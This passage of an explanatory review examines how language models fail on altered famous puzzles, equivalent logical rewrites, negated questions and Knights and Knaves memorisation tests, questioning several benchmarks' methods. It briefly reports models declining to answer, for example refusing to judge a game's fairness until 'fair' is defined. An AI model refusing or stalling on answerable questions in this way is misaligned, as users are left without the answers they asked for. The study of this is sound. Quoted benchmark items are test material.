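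Several models answered "switch". The story still has three doors, a car and a host who offers a switch, so it is closer to an altered puzzle than to a disguised one. These models recognised the puzzle and gave its usual answer, whereas a disguise should cause failures by removing familiar words. The average drop seems to include this puzzle. If so, the average mixes two opposite effects of familiarity.

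### Easy questions in famous words

Altered puzzles can be much easier than the originals, so extra difficulty can't explain a drop in accuracy on them. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, the source of the altered Linda problem, has 97 puzzles of this kind. One of the originals concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a different yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

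Four people checked the solutions. For most of the models, they also counted how many wrong solutions were nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution, and how many others reused some step or assumption from it. The number of wrong solutions below is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Altered puzzles (%) | Wrong on altered puzzles | Nearly the old solution | Other wrong solutions with old material |
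|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 78 | 31 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 50 | 14 | 23 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 39 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 36 | 20 | 10 |

More than half of the wrong solutions from o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closely copied the old solution. For all four models, roughly three quarters or more of the wrong solutions contained something from the original puzzle, a pattern that random errors would not produce. The score of the newer reasoning model o3 fell less, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

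A correct final answer can also hide the problem. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but only by working through the proof for the original puzzle and finding that the contradiction no longer arose. It missed the simpler solution of pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

The same researchers then disguised 64 of the altered puzzles. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. The puzzles were just as easy but no longer looked like the famous ones. All nine models did better on the disguised versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%.

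The improvement after rewording is the best evidence in this group of experiments that familiar wording can itself cause mistakes. If the models had failed only because the altered puzzles were hard, rewording them would probably not have helped. However, two language models wrote the first drafts of the disguised versions, so clearer wording may account for some of the improvement. Recall is also not the whole problem, because GPT-4o still missed nearly half of the easy puzzles after the famous wording was removed.

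*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes trivial questions that imitate well-known paradoxes. One resembles the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. The model o3 often tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution. It did better when the researchers added unrelated mathematical puzzles to the question, apparently because the paradox was harder to recognise. The added text should have made the question harder to read, so the difficulty of reading it can't explain the improvement.

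### Lions, ants and cowboys

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. The leading models were close to perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed, so the difference between them is not due to chance.

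In one riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, which have starved to death. In a variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. One model still chose the lions. Its explanation included the new number but gave the false reason that three days without food would leave them dead or too weak to hurt him.

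Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this error "phantom recall" and describe it as one of the two dominant errors. But their detailed classification sorts individual steps by whether the premise and the conclusion are sound, and has no category for repeating the original solution, so there is no count to compare with the one for the chameleon puzzles. They also report that people do better than the models on the variants.

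Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. The original riddle is usually answered by saying the river is frozen. The variant mentions a hot day, which makes ice unlikely, but baldness is a new trick that doesn't follow from a plain reading of the text, so a model could miss it without recalling the original answer.

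Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested people and more recent models on the same items. They took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

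Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. A group of 100 people averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The researchers ran every model without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the results describe quick answers.

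A model might invent a trick rather than remember one, because a riddle that ends with "How is this possible?" suggests that something strange has happened. To test for memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model could do this, the more likely it was to solve the real riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. A general habit of looking for tricks doesn't easily explain why the effect depends on which riddles a model knows.

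The comparison with humans is not entirely fair, because the models knew many of the real riddles and most of the people probably didn't. The researchers left out the few responses from people who already knew the riddle, and the human score on the real riddles was low. A better comparison would use people who had heard the cowboy riddle many times before seeing the version with Monday, because only they would have an old answer to suppress.

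### Did the models take the change for a misprint?

People also give old answers to altered questions. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Warning people that some questions contain errors reduces it but doesn't remove it. So giving the old answer doesn't by itself show that a person or model can't reason.

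A model might also notice the change and decide that it is a mistake. Most users who type out a famous puzzle with one word wrong probably want the famous answer. In one *Phantom Recall* variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. The official probability of a collision is zero, because they all go the same way. In the usual puzzle, each ant chooses its direction at random, and the answer is 3/4. One model answered 3/4 and stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Marking this as failed reasoning seems harsh, because nobody can randomly pick the only option and the correction is reasonable.

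Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested the misprint explanation directly. They collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and changed each one slightly. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The researchers chose originals that leading models could solve, so some drop was to be expected, but the average score fell by about 52 points.

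They then repeated the test, this time also telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal meaning strictly. In a further test, they first showed the models five other altered problems with their solutions.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Altered, with the instruction (%) | Altered, after five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
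| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 27.8 |

The instruction helped all five of these models, so they had probably been treating some of the changes as misprints and correcting them. But it closed only a small part of the gap, and scores across all the models were still about 47 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too literal, for example by refusing to judge whether a game was fair until someone defined "fair".

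In 32 of the 158 pairs, the altered problem has no solution, and the instruction's guarantee that the problem is correct could easily suggest that it has one. Even so, the guarantee raised o1's score on these problems from 14% to 27%. Adding one solved example of an unsolvable problem raised it to 41% and raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but R1 reached only 11%. GPT-4.5 could evidently recognise many of these problems as unsolvable once the example showed that this was an acceptable answer, which fits the idea that the model has a method it doesn't always use.

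*Phantom Recall* includes a similar test with a longer prompt. The prompt forbade memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the puzzle didn't state, and told the models to read the problem twice and check their answer. Five small open models gained about 5 to 10 points. The instructions to reread and check may account for some or all of that gain.

Yan and colleagues went furthest, showing each model the original problem and its solution as an example and telling it to take the new wording literally. Because o1 could compare the two versions, a change from "towards each other" to "in opposite directions" would have been hard to mistake for a typo. It solved 49% of the altered problems.

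## Equivalent rewrites of the same logic

Famous puzzles test memory as well as logic. To reduce the role of memory, researchers can write ordinary problems and restate their sentences according to a law of logic. An equivalent rewrite is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence, so it can't change the answer. These are the most common laws, with an example of each:

| Law | Original | Equivalent rewrite |
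|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive: "if P, then Q" becomes "if not Q, then not P" | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. |
| Double negation: "P" becomes "not not P" | The shop is open. | It is not true that the shop is not open. |
| De Morgan's laws: "not both P and Q" becomes "not P or not Q", and "neither P nor Q" becomes "not P and not Q" | Ana does not own both a cat and a dog. | Ana does not own a cat, or she does not own a dog. |
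| Material implication: "if P, then Q" becomes "not P or Q" | If the alarm rings, Ben wakes up. | The alarm does not ring, or Ben wakes up. |

The contrapositive swaps the two halves of an "if" sentence and negates both. Swapping them without the negations gives a different claim, "If the ground is wet, it is raining", which is false when the water came from a hose. Material implication holds in standard logic, but in everyday speech "if" usually suggests a connection between the two halves, and the version with "or" does not.

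An equivalent rewrite moves or replaces the words "if", "not", "and" and "or". Changing a name or the grammatical voice leaves these words where they were, as when Ben becomes Carla or "the dog bit the postman" becomes "the postman was bitten by the dog".

Starting from a law also avoids word substitutions that accidentally change the logic. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "My car has four wheels", which implies that the speaker owns a car. If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, that conclusion no longer follows, and a model should change its answer. *LGMT* therefore applies the laws to logical formulas and translates the results into English, though the translation can still be wrong or awkward.

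### Five versions of one question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a test called CRTBench from 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewrites. In one family, the base question gives the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and the fact that it is raining. The model must then say whether the ground is wet. The rewrites include the contrapositive of the rule, a double negation in the question, a negation that reverses the correct answer, and a change to the passive voice. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

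Family consistency is the share of families in which a model gets all five questions right. The name is slightly misleading, because a model that gave the same wrong answer five times would be consistent in the ordinary sense but still fail.

With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got only 60.3% of the families entirely right. Some gap is expected, because a family counts as right only if all five answers are correct. If the model had a 98.9% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right with probability 0.989⁵, or 94.6%. That accounts for 4.3 points of the 38.6-point gap, and the remaining 34.3 need another explanation.

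The same calculation gives a different picture for most of the other models:

| Model | Base questions (%) | Families expected from independent slips (%) | Families entirely right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 86.6 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 93.2 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
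| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 77.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 69.2 | 86.6 |

In the last five rows, the models got more families right than would be expected if their errors were independent. Their errors must have clustered, with several in one family and none in most others. The gap between the two published scores is therefore no evidence that the rewrites were harder for these models than the base questions. Only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, both without reasoning, got fewer families right than expected.

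GPT-5.4-mini's failures came mostly from two kinds of rewrite. It scored 72.4% on contrapositives (about 80 failures in 290 questions) and 84.6% on double negations, compared with 98.7% on passives (about 4 failures in 300). Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewrites cause the inconsistency and surface changes do not. But GPT-5.4-mini scored 100% on the 50 De Morgan rewrites, which are also logical rewrites, so the cause seems to be more specific than logical rewriting in general.

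### The extra step in a contrapositive

Two sentences can be true in the same circumstances and still take different amounts of work to use. With the original rule about rain, the solver needs one step:

- If it is raining, the ground is wet. It is raining. So the ground is wet.

Logicians call this step modus ponens. With the contrapositive, the fact that it is raining doesn't match the first half of the rule, so the solver has to work backwards:

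- If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. Suppose the ground is not wet. Then it is not raining. But it is raining, so the supposition is false and the ground is wet.

This is modus tollens. A solver could instead convert the rule back to its original form and then apply it, but that also adds a step. A sound but fallible reasoner would therefore make more mistakes on the second version.

People certainly respond differently to equivalent forms of the same rule. In Wason's card task, they choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Most turn over the D, which takes modus ponens, but miss the 7. The 7 matters because the rule's contrapositive is that a card without a 3 can't have a D.

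Hasan and colleagues' questions about "probably" and "might" include both forward and backward inferences. In both, the rule is that if Savir goes to the party, Ashwin goes too. Across the 29 models, accuracy was 69.5% when Savir would probably go and the question was about Ashwin, and 54.7% when Ashwin would probably not go and the question was about Savir. The rule was worded the same way each time, so rewording it can't explain the difference. However, the backward inference involves more negatives, which may be part of the difficulty.

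If contrapositives are harder mainly because they take an extra step, models should do better on them when they can reason longer. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini's score on contrapositives rose from 72.4% to 94.5%, and the reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.6%. But telling GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step only raised its family consistency from 60.3% to 61.7%, which is hard to explain if the model only lacked space for one more step.

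A fairer comparison would keep the rewritten rule and change the fact to "the ground is not wet." The contrapositive then leads in one step to "it is not raining." A model that drew this conclusion but failed when the fact was "it is raining" would have trouble with the backward step, not the wording of the rule. CRTBench doesn't include this comparison, so the 26-point difference between contrapositives and passives can't be attributed to wording alone.

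### Questions with "not" in them

The double negation in the rain family reads "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", and the official answer is "yes", which is correct if the question is taken literally. But people often use "Is it not the case that...?", like "Does it not follow that...?", to seek agreement. On that reading, the person asking is suggesting that the ground is dry, and the right reply is "no". The capital letters make the literal reading more likely, but not certain.

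Negation accounts for much of GPT-5.4's inconsistency when reasoning is off. It failed 47 of the 350 families, including 25 of the 50 in the nested negation category. One question in this category puts three negations in front of the statement that cats are mammals, so the correct answer is "no". With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 failed only 3 of these 50 families.

Hasan and colleagues asked the same negated questions with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and with a separate "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). They did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". The correct answer was the same in each pair. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. A model that simply failed to follow the logic would have scored around 50%. Sonnet mostly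 gave the opposite of the official answer, as it would if it treated the questions as requests for agreement.

A model can therefore do badly on negated questions for at least two reasons. It may prefer one answer whatever the question, or it may handle plain questions well and be thrown by the negation. Hasan and colleagues measure these separately:

answer bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct

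polarity sensitivity = accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on negated questions

Both give valid and invalid inferences equal weight. The columns below give accuracy on each kind of question, with the correct answer in brackets:

| Model | Valid, plain (yes) | Valid, negated (no) | Invalid, plain (no) | Invalid, negated (yes) | Answer bias | Polarity sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
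| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 | +84 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | −25 | +38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 | −20 | +41 |

The small Qwen model answered "yes" to nearly every question, so negating the question made no difference to its overall accuracy. Gemma answered almost all plain questions correctly, whether or not the inference was valid, so it could evidently tell valid inferences from invalid ones. Its low scores come from the negated questions.

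The lowest figures, in the column for invalid inferences, are partly due to the answer key. One problem states that Savir might be at a party and asks whether it is false that he will probably be there. The official answer is "yes", because "probably" doesn't follow from "might". But a claim that doesn't follow can still be true, and Savir might well be likely to be there, so "no" is at least as reasonable. CRTBench avoids this problem by offering "cannot be determined" as an answer.

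### "Cannot be determined"

That third answer caused the strangest result in CRTBench. High reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4 with nested negation, conditional fallacies and simple "if" arguments, but its overall family consistency stayed at 86.6% because its consistency on quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") fell from 92% to 20%. The model failed 47 families both with and without high effort, but with high effort 40 of them were in the quantifier category.

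Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, compared with only 5 without reasoning. They marked all 119 answers wrong and describe this behavior as overcautious hedging.

There is another possibility. In traditional Aristotelian logic, "all unicorns are mammals" implies that some unicorns are mammals, because it assumes that unicorns exist. Logicians call this assumption existential import, and modern logic doesn't make it. In modern logic, the statement means only that nothing is a unicorn without being a mammal, which is true even if there are no unicorns. A careful modern logician who was told only that all unicorns are mammals would therefore answer "cannot be determined" when asked whether some unicorns are mammals.

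In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use traditional or modern logic. Traditional logic accepts 24 forms of syllogism. Modern logic also accepts 15 of these, but the other 9 need the assumption that a class has members. On 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese, GPT-5 accepted every example of the 15 forms and rejected every example of the other 9, even when the class plainly had members. GPT-4o mostly accepted all 24 forms.

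Turning on reasoning can shift a model from traditional to modern logic. On English syllogisms about things that exist, Qwen3-8B's agreement with traditional logic fell from 85% to 65% in thinking mode, while its agreement with modern logic rose from 70% to 98%. GPT-5.4 may have shifted the same way on CRTBench. If the benchmark's quantifier questions ask whether "some" follows from "all", then high reasoning effort made the model stricter about that inference, and its stricter answers were scored as mistakes.

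Gu and Chen's paper gives no example of a quantifier question and doesn't say whether the classes have members, so this explanation remains a guess. The model gave the disputed answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 double negations, 26 reversed questions and 26 quantifier rewrites, but only 5 contrapositives. The drop counts against the explanation, because a contrapositive doesn't show that a class has members.

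These counts are also inconsistent with the published scores for each kind of rewrite. The paper defines each score as the share of families in which a model gets both the base question and the rewrite right. GPT-5.4 got at least 38 of 350 double negations wrong, so it could have scored at most 89.1%, but the paper reports 95.4%. The scores may instead count how often a model's answer to the rewrite matches its answer to the base question, right or wrong. The difference between the two definitions hardly affects GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, because it got nearly all the base questions right.

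Other researchers handle existential import by stating a rule. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) assumes throughout that every class has members and notes that this affects some answers. The SemEval competition made the same assumption, but the theorem prover that Kartáč and colleagues used did not, so their program added the missing "some" statements. A model can't determine which convention applies unless the question states it.

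### Synonyms and sentence structure

The small effect of the passive voice in CRTBench agrees with a broader test of vocabulary and grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions reworded with synonyms and on questions with changed sentence structure, such as from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, while structural changes lowered it by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on abstract knowledge of grammar.

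But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and some of the synonyms replaced the technical terms that a question was about. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original terms are names of theories, so a psychology student might hesitate over the synonyms too. A language model chose the synonyms, and the paper doesn't report that people checked whether they kept the meaning. Replacing "some" with "a subset of" raised a similar doubt in the Linda experiments.

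The results on SQuAD, a reading test in which models find the answer in a passage, support this objection. The researchers told the rewriting model not to change the answer's wording in the passage. Synonyms lowered the average score by 3.4 points and changes of structure by 2.7, so most of the difference between the two kinds of rewrite disappeared. The tasks differ in other ways as well, but damaged terms probably explain much of the drop on MMLU. They would also explain why larger models lost more there, since replacing a theory's name can lower a model's score only if the model had learned that name.

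### Flips in both directions

None of these tests repeated an identical question, so none has a noise baseline. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured one in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. They also wrote longer problems that require chaining several rules.

In one example, Aurora studies cinema and doesn't collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema can appreciate film history. If Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. It follows in two steps that she contributes. Liu and colleagues kept the facts the same and rewrote the rules using material implication, double negation or De Morgan's laws. In a mixed set, a program picked one of these laws at random for each step.

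The three models tested, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next 80B, were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on the mixed set than on the originals. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers changed, counting any change among "true", "false" and "uncertain". Far fewer answers changed when the same models answered the original questions again, only 2.6% for Qwen3-Next. Random variation on the original questions is therefore much too small to explain the changes.

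The rewritten problems are harder to read, though. Rewritten by material implication, the rule about preservation begins "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history" and ends, after a comma, with "or she contributes to film preservation". The "not" should cover only the part before the comma. If it covers the whole sentence, the rule means that Aurora does not contribute. The general rule about cinema has the same form, and the same misreading makes it mean that nobody studies cinema, which contradicts one of the facts.

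Liu and colleagues offer two arguments that difficulty isn't the main cause. First, they compare rewritten sets with each other, since these should be about equally hard. Qwen3-Next's answers differed between the mixed set and the material implication set on 19.2% of problems, well above its 2.6% noise baseline. But that baseline comes from the easier original questions, and a model's answers may vary more from run to run on harder ones.

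Qwen3-Next got 66.9% of the mixed problems right. If it had a 66.9% chance of solving each problem, two runs on the same set would differ in correctness on about 44% of the problems (2 × 0.669 × 0.331). If it always solved the same two thirds, the figure would be zero. The observed 19.2% is well inside this range, so the comparison needs a noise baseline for the rewritten questions too.

Second, Liu and colleagues argue that extra difficulty would have produced mostly flips from right to wrong. Between the material implication set and the mixed set, however, o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%.

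Near-equal flips show that the two rewritten sets were about equally hard for o3 on average, since the difference between 12.5 and 10.8 is the difference in accuracy, 1.7 points. They can't show that the rewritten sets were as easy as the originals. Where accuracy fell by 20 points between the original and mixed sets, flips from right to wrong must have outnumbered flips from wrong to right by 20 in every 100 problems, which is the imbalance that extra difficulty would produce.

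Equal numbers of flips in each direction also don't show what causes them. Under McNemar's test, which Jiang and colleagues used on the Linda problems, a sound reasoner that slips at random should produce an even split. Liu and colleagues take much the same pattern as evidence that models fail to recognise equivalent logic. The pattern fits both explanations, because a model could be thrown by one wording on some problems and by the other wording on different problems, or it could be slipping at random on problems near the limit of its ability. Asking each version many times would separate the two, because random slips would fall on different problems from run to run, while a reaction to the wording would recur on the same problems.

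Liu and colleagues also listed the equivalence laws in the prompt, with explanations. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed set rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen3-Next's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. These small changes suggest that the models weren't just missing a rule.

### Giving a model the logical form

Liu and colleagues also tried to make models more consistent. Their method, LoGIST, turns the premises into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "true" or "false". If the questions come in a fixed order, equivalent sets of premises always produce the same diagram. A small neural network converts the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model receives along with the text.

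Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,500 problems whose rules all used "if", then tested on rewritten rules. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, 37.1% of its answers changed between the original and mixed sets. Adding LoGIST reduced this to 16.6%. Consistency improved much more than accuracy, which rose from 62.7% to 66.8% on the mixed set.

This shows that a model can become less sensitive to wording when it receives a representation that doesn't vary with the wording. It reveals less about what the model does unaided, because drawing the diagram amounts to solving the problem. The first question in Aurora's diagram is whether she contributes to film preservation, and "no" leads straight to "false", so the premises can't all be true unless she contributes. That is the conclusion the model is supposed to reach.

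Llama gained little from reading the same diagram as text, even though the text contained the answer. In a version of the experiment where the model learned from worked solutions, adding the written diagram raised accuracy on the mixed set only from 63.5% to 63.9%, and slightly more answers changed than before.

### Different logic, same answer

An equivalent rewrite changes the wording of a sentence but keeps its logic. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) instead changed the logic while keeping the sentences as similar as possible. For example, they changed "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "the blue book is to the left of the yellow book". Other edits replaced "or" with "and" or removed a "not". After each edit, a solver program worked out the new answer, and for the first experiment the researchers kept only edits that did not change the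 answer.

The problems came from three public collections. In FOLIO, the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Logical Deduction problems are about the order of objects in a row, and AR-LSAT contains logic games from the American law school admission test. The researchers tested seven small and medium-sized open models and edited a problem up to five times, keeping the earlier edits each time.

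The edits hardly changed accuracy. Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2% on FOLIO before any edits, and 82.1% after one edit and again after two. This stability is partly due to how accuracy was calculated. Only 26 of the 117 FOLIO problems allowed a second edit, and the other 91 were counted with their original answers.

Thatikonda and colleagues therefore also counted flips among the problems that had changed:

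flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / all edited problems

For Gemma 3 27B on FOLIO, the rate after one edit was 16.2%, or 11 of 68 problems. Its score rose by one problem, so 6 flips must have gone from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. These are the flip rates after one edit for four models, each writing out its steps:

| Model | FOLIO (%) | Logical Deduction (%) | AR-LSAT (%) |
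|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.2 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.2 | 9.7 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.3 | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

Thatikonda and colleagues read the flips as a sign that models do not reliably base their reasoning on a problem's logical structure. But their study also lacks a noise baseline. Gemini, tested in its default thinking mode, was almost perfectly stable on Logical Deduction and flipped much more on the harder law school problems, as a fallible reasoner would.

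Flips are also less suspicious here than in an equivalent rewrite, because the edit changes the problem itself, which may then need a longer or shorter argument to reach the same answer. The researchers checked this where they could, but proof length changed in only 15 edited problems, and only one Gemma model tended to flip more as the change grew. Among problems where the written reasoning became much longer or shorter, no two models consistently flipped on the same ones. If certain edits had made problems harder, the models should have tended to fail on the same problems. The pattern looks more like individual slips, or sensitivities that differ from model to model.

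### When the answer changes too

In a second experiment, Thatikonda and colleagues made single edits, some of which changed the correct answer. The figures below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unedited problems.

| Model | FOLIO, same answer | FOLIO, new answer | Logical Deduction, same answer | Logical Deduction, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | +2.8 | −13.0 |
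| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | −4.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | +3.1 | −8.2 |

On FOLIO, both kinds of edit change a word or two, so unfamiliar wording alone can't explain why only the edits that changed the answer lowered the scores. Models may have learned the original answers, since the collections are public. Thatikonda and colleagues also point out that reaching a new answer often takes substantially different reasoning, so the problems with new answers may be harder. Only 50 FOLIO problems could be edited to change the answer.

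The wrong answers help to decide between these explanations, because a model that remembers the original answer should give it again. Gemma 3 27B did so on 27.5% of the FOLIO problems whose correct answer had changed, and Qwen3 4B on 15.9%. But FOLIO has only three possible answers, so about half of wrong answers would match the old one by chance. Gemma got roughly 43% of these problems wrong, so a little under two thirds of its errors repeated the old answer. For Qwen, the share was about 55%. With only 69 edited problems, neither share is clearly above the half expected by chance.

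On Logical Deduction, about half of Gemma's errors repeated the old answer. This is better evidence that Gemma favours the old answer, because many of these questions have more than two wrong options. But the edited problem differs from the original by a single relation, so a model that misread "left" as "right" would reach the old answer by sound reasoning, even if it had never seen the original problem.

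## Knights and Knaves: memorising and reasoning in the same model

Most experimenters can only estimate which problems a model has seen before. Fascendini and colleagues, for example, judged how well models knew each riddle by asking them to complete it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, removed this uncertainty by generating new puzzles and training two models on some of them. They then tested the models on the same puzzles, on changed versions and on puzzles left out of training.

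The puzzles are set on an island with only two kinds of people. Knights always tell the truth, and knaves always lie. The task is to work out who is which. In one puzzle, Oliver claims that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, in other words, that they are both the same kind.

Jacob claims that he and Oliver are of the same kind. Suppose that Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, his claim is false, but a knight can't make a false claim. If Jacob is a knave, his claim is true, but a knave can't make a true one. Oliver must therefore be a knight. His own claim is then true, so Jacob is a knave. This is consistent, because Jacob's claim is then false.

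The experiments used puzzles with two to eight people. An answer counted as correct only if it identified everybody, so random guessing would solve one in four of the two-person puzzles and one in 256 of the eight-person puzzles.

### Six ways to change a puzzle

Xie and colleagues made six kinds of change, shown here on the puzzle about Oliver and Jacob:

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
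| Uncommon names | Oliver and Jacob become Elowen and Osiris | Same roles |
| New role labels | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Same roles |
| New order | Jacob's claim comes before Oliver's | Same roles |
| Swapped labels | Knaves tell the truth and knights lie | Same people tell the truth |
| New detail in one claim | Oliver claims that he and Jacob are both knights | Both are knights |
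| New claim | Oliver claims that if he is a knight, so is Jacob | Both are knights |

Changing the names, labels or order in a puzzle doesn't affect its logic, but changing a claim does. A program solved each puzzle with a changed claim and kept it only if it had exactly one solution, which had to differ from the original. A model that repeats the original puzzle's answer from memory is therefore always wrong, as it is with an altered famous puzzle.

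The check for a single solution matters because changing one word can easily leave a puzzle without one. In an illustration in the final version of the paper, published under the same title (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Jacob claims that Oliver is a *knave* if and only if Jacob is a knight, while Oliver's claim stays the same. Oliver must now be a knave, but Jacob could be a knight or a knave.

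### The memorisation score

A student who has memorised last year's exam will do well on the same questions and badly on slightly different ones. Xie and colleagues based their measure of memorisation, LiMem, on this idea:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles, and 540 of those 900 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 0.6. LiMem, the share of all puzzles that flip from right to wrong, is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. Unlike McNemar's test, LiMem does not include flips from wrong to right.

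Random mistakes therefore raise the score too. A model that has memorised nothing and has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, changed or not, would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose a model solves the same share *p* of the original and changed puzzles, and solving one version doesn't make it less likely to solve the other. Apart from sampling error, its LiMem is then at most *p* × (1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25.

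The limit helps judge the models that Xie and colleagues tested without extra training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.3 on three-person puzzles, which they took as a sign of memorisation. But the model solved 63% of these puzzles, so slips could account for up to 0.23 of the score. The rest is about seven puzzles in 100, which could be chance. The puzzles were also newly generated, so the model can't have memorised their answers, although it may have relied on patterns from similar ones.

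### Before and after training

These were some of the scores before training, in percent:

| | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
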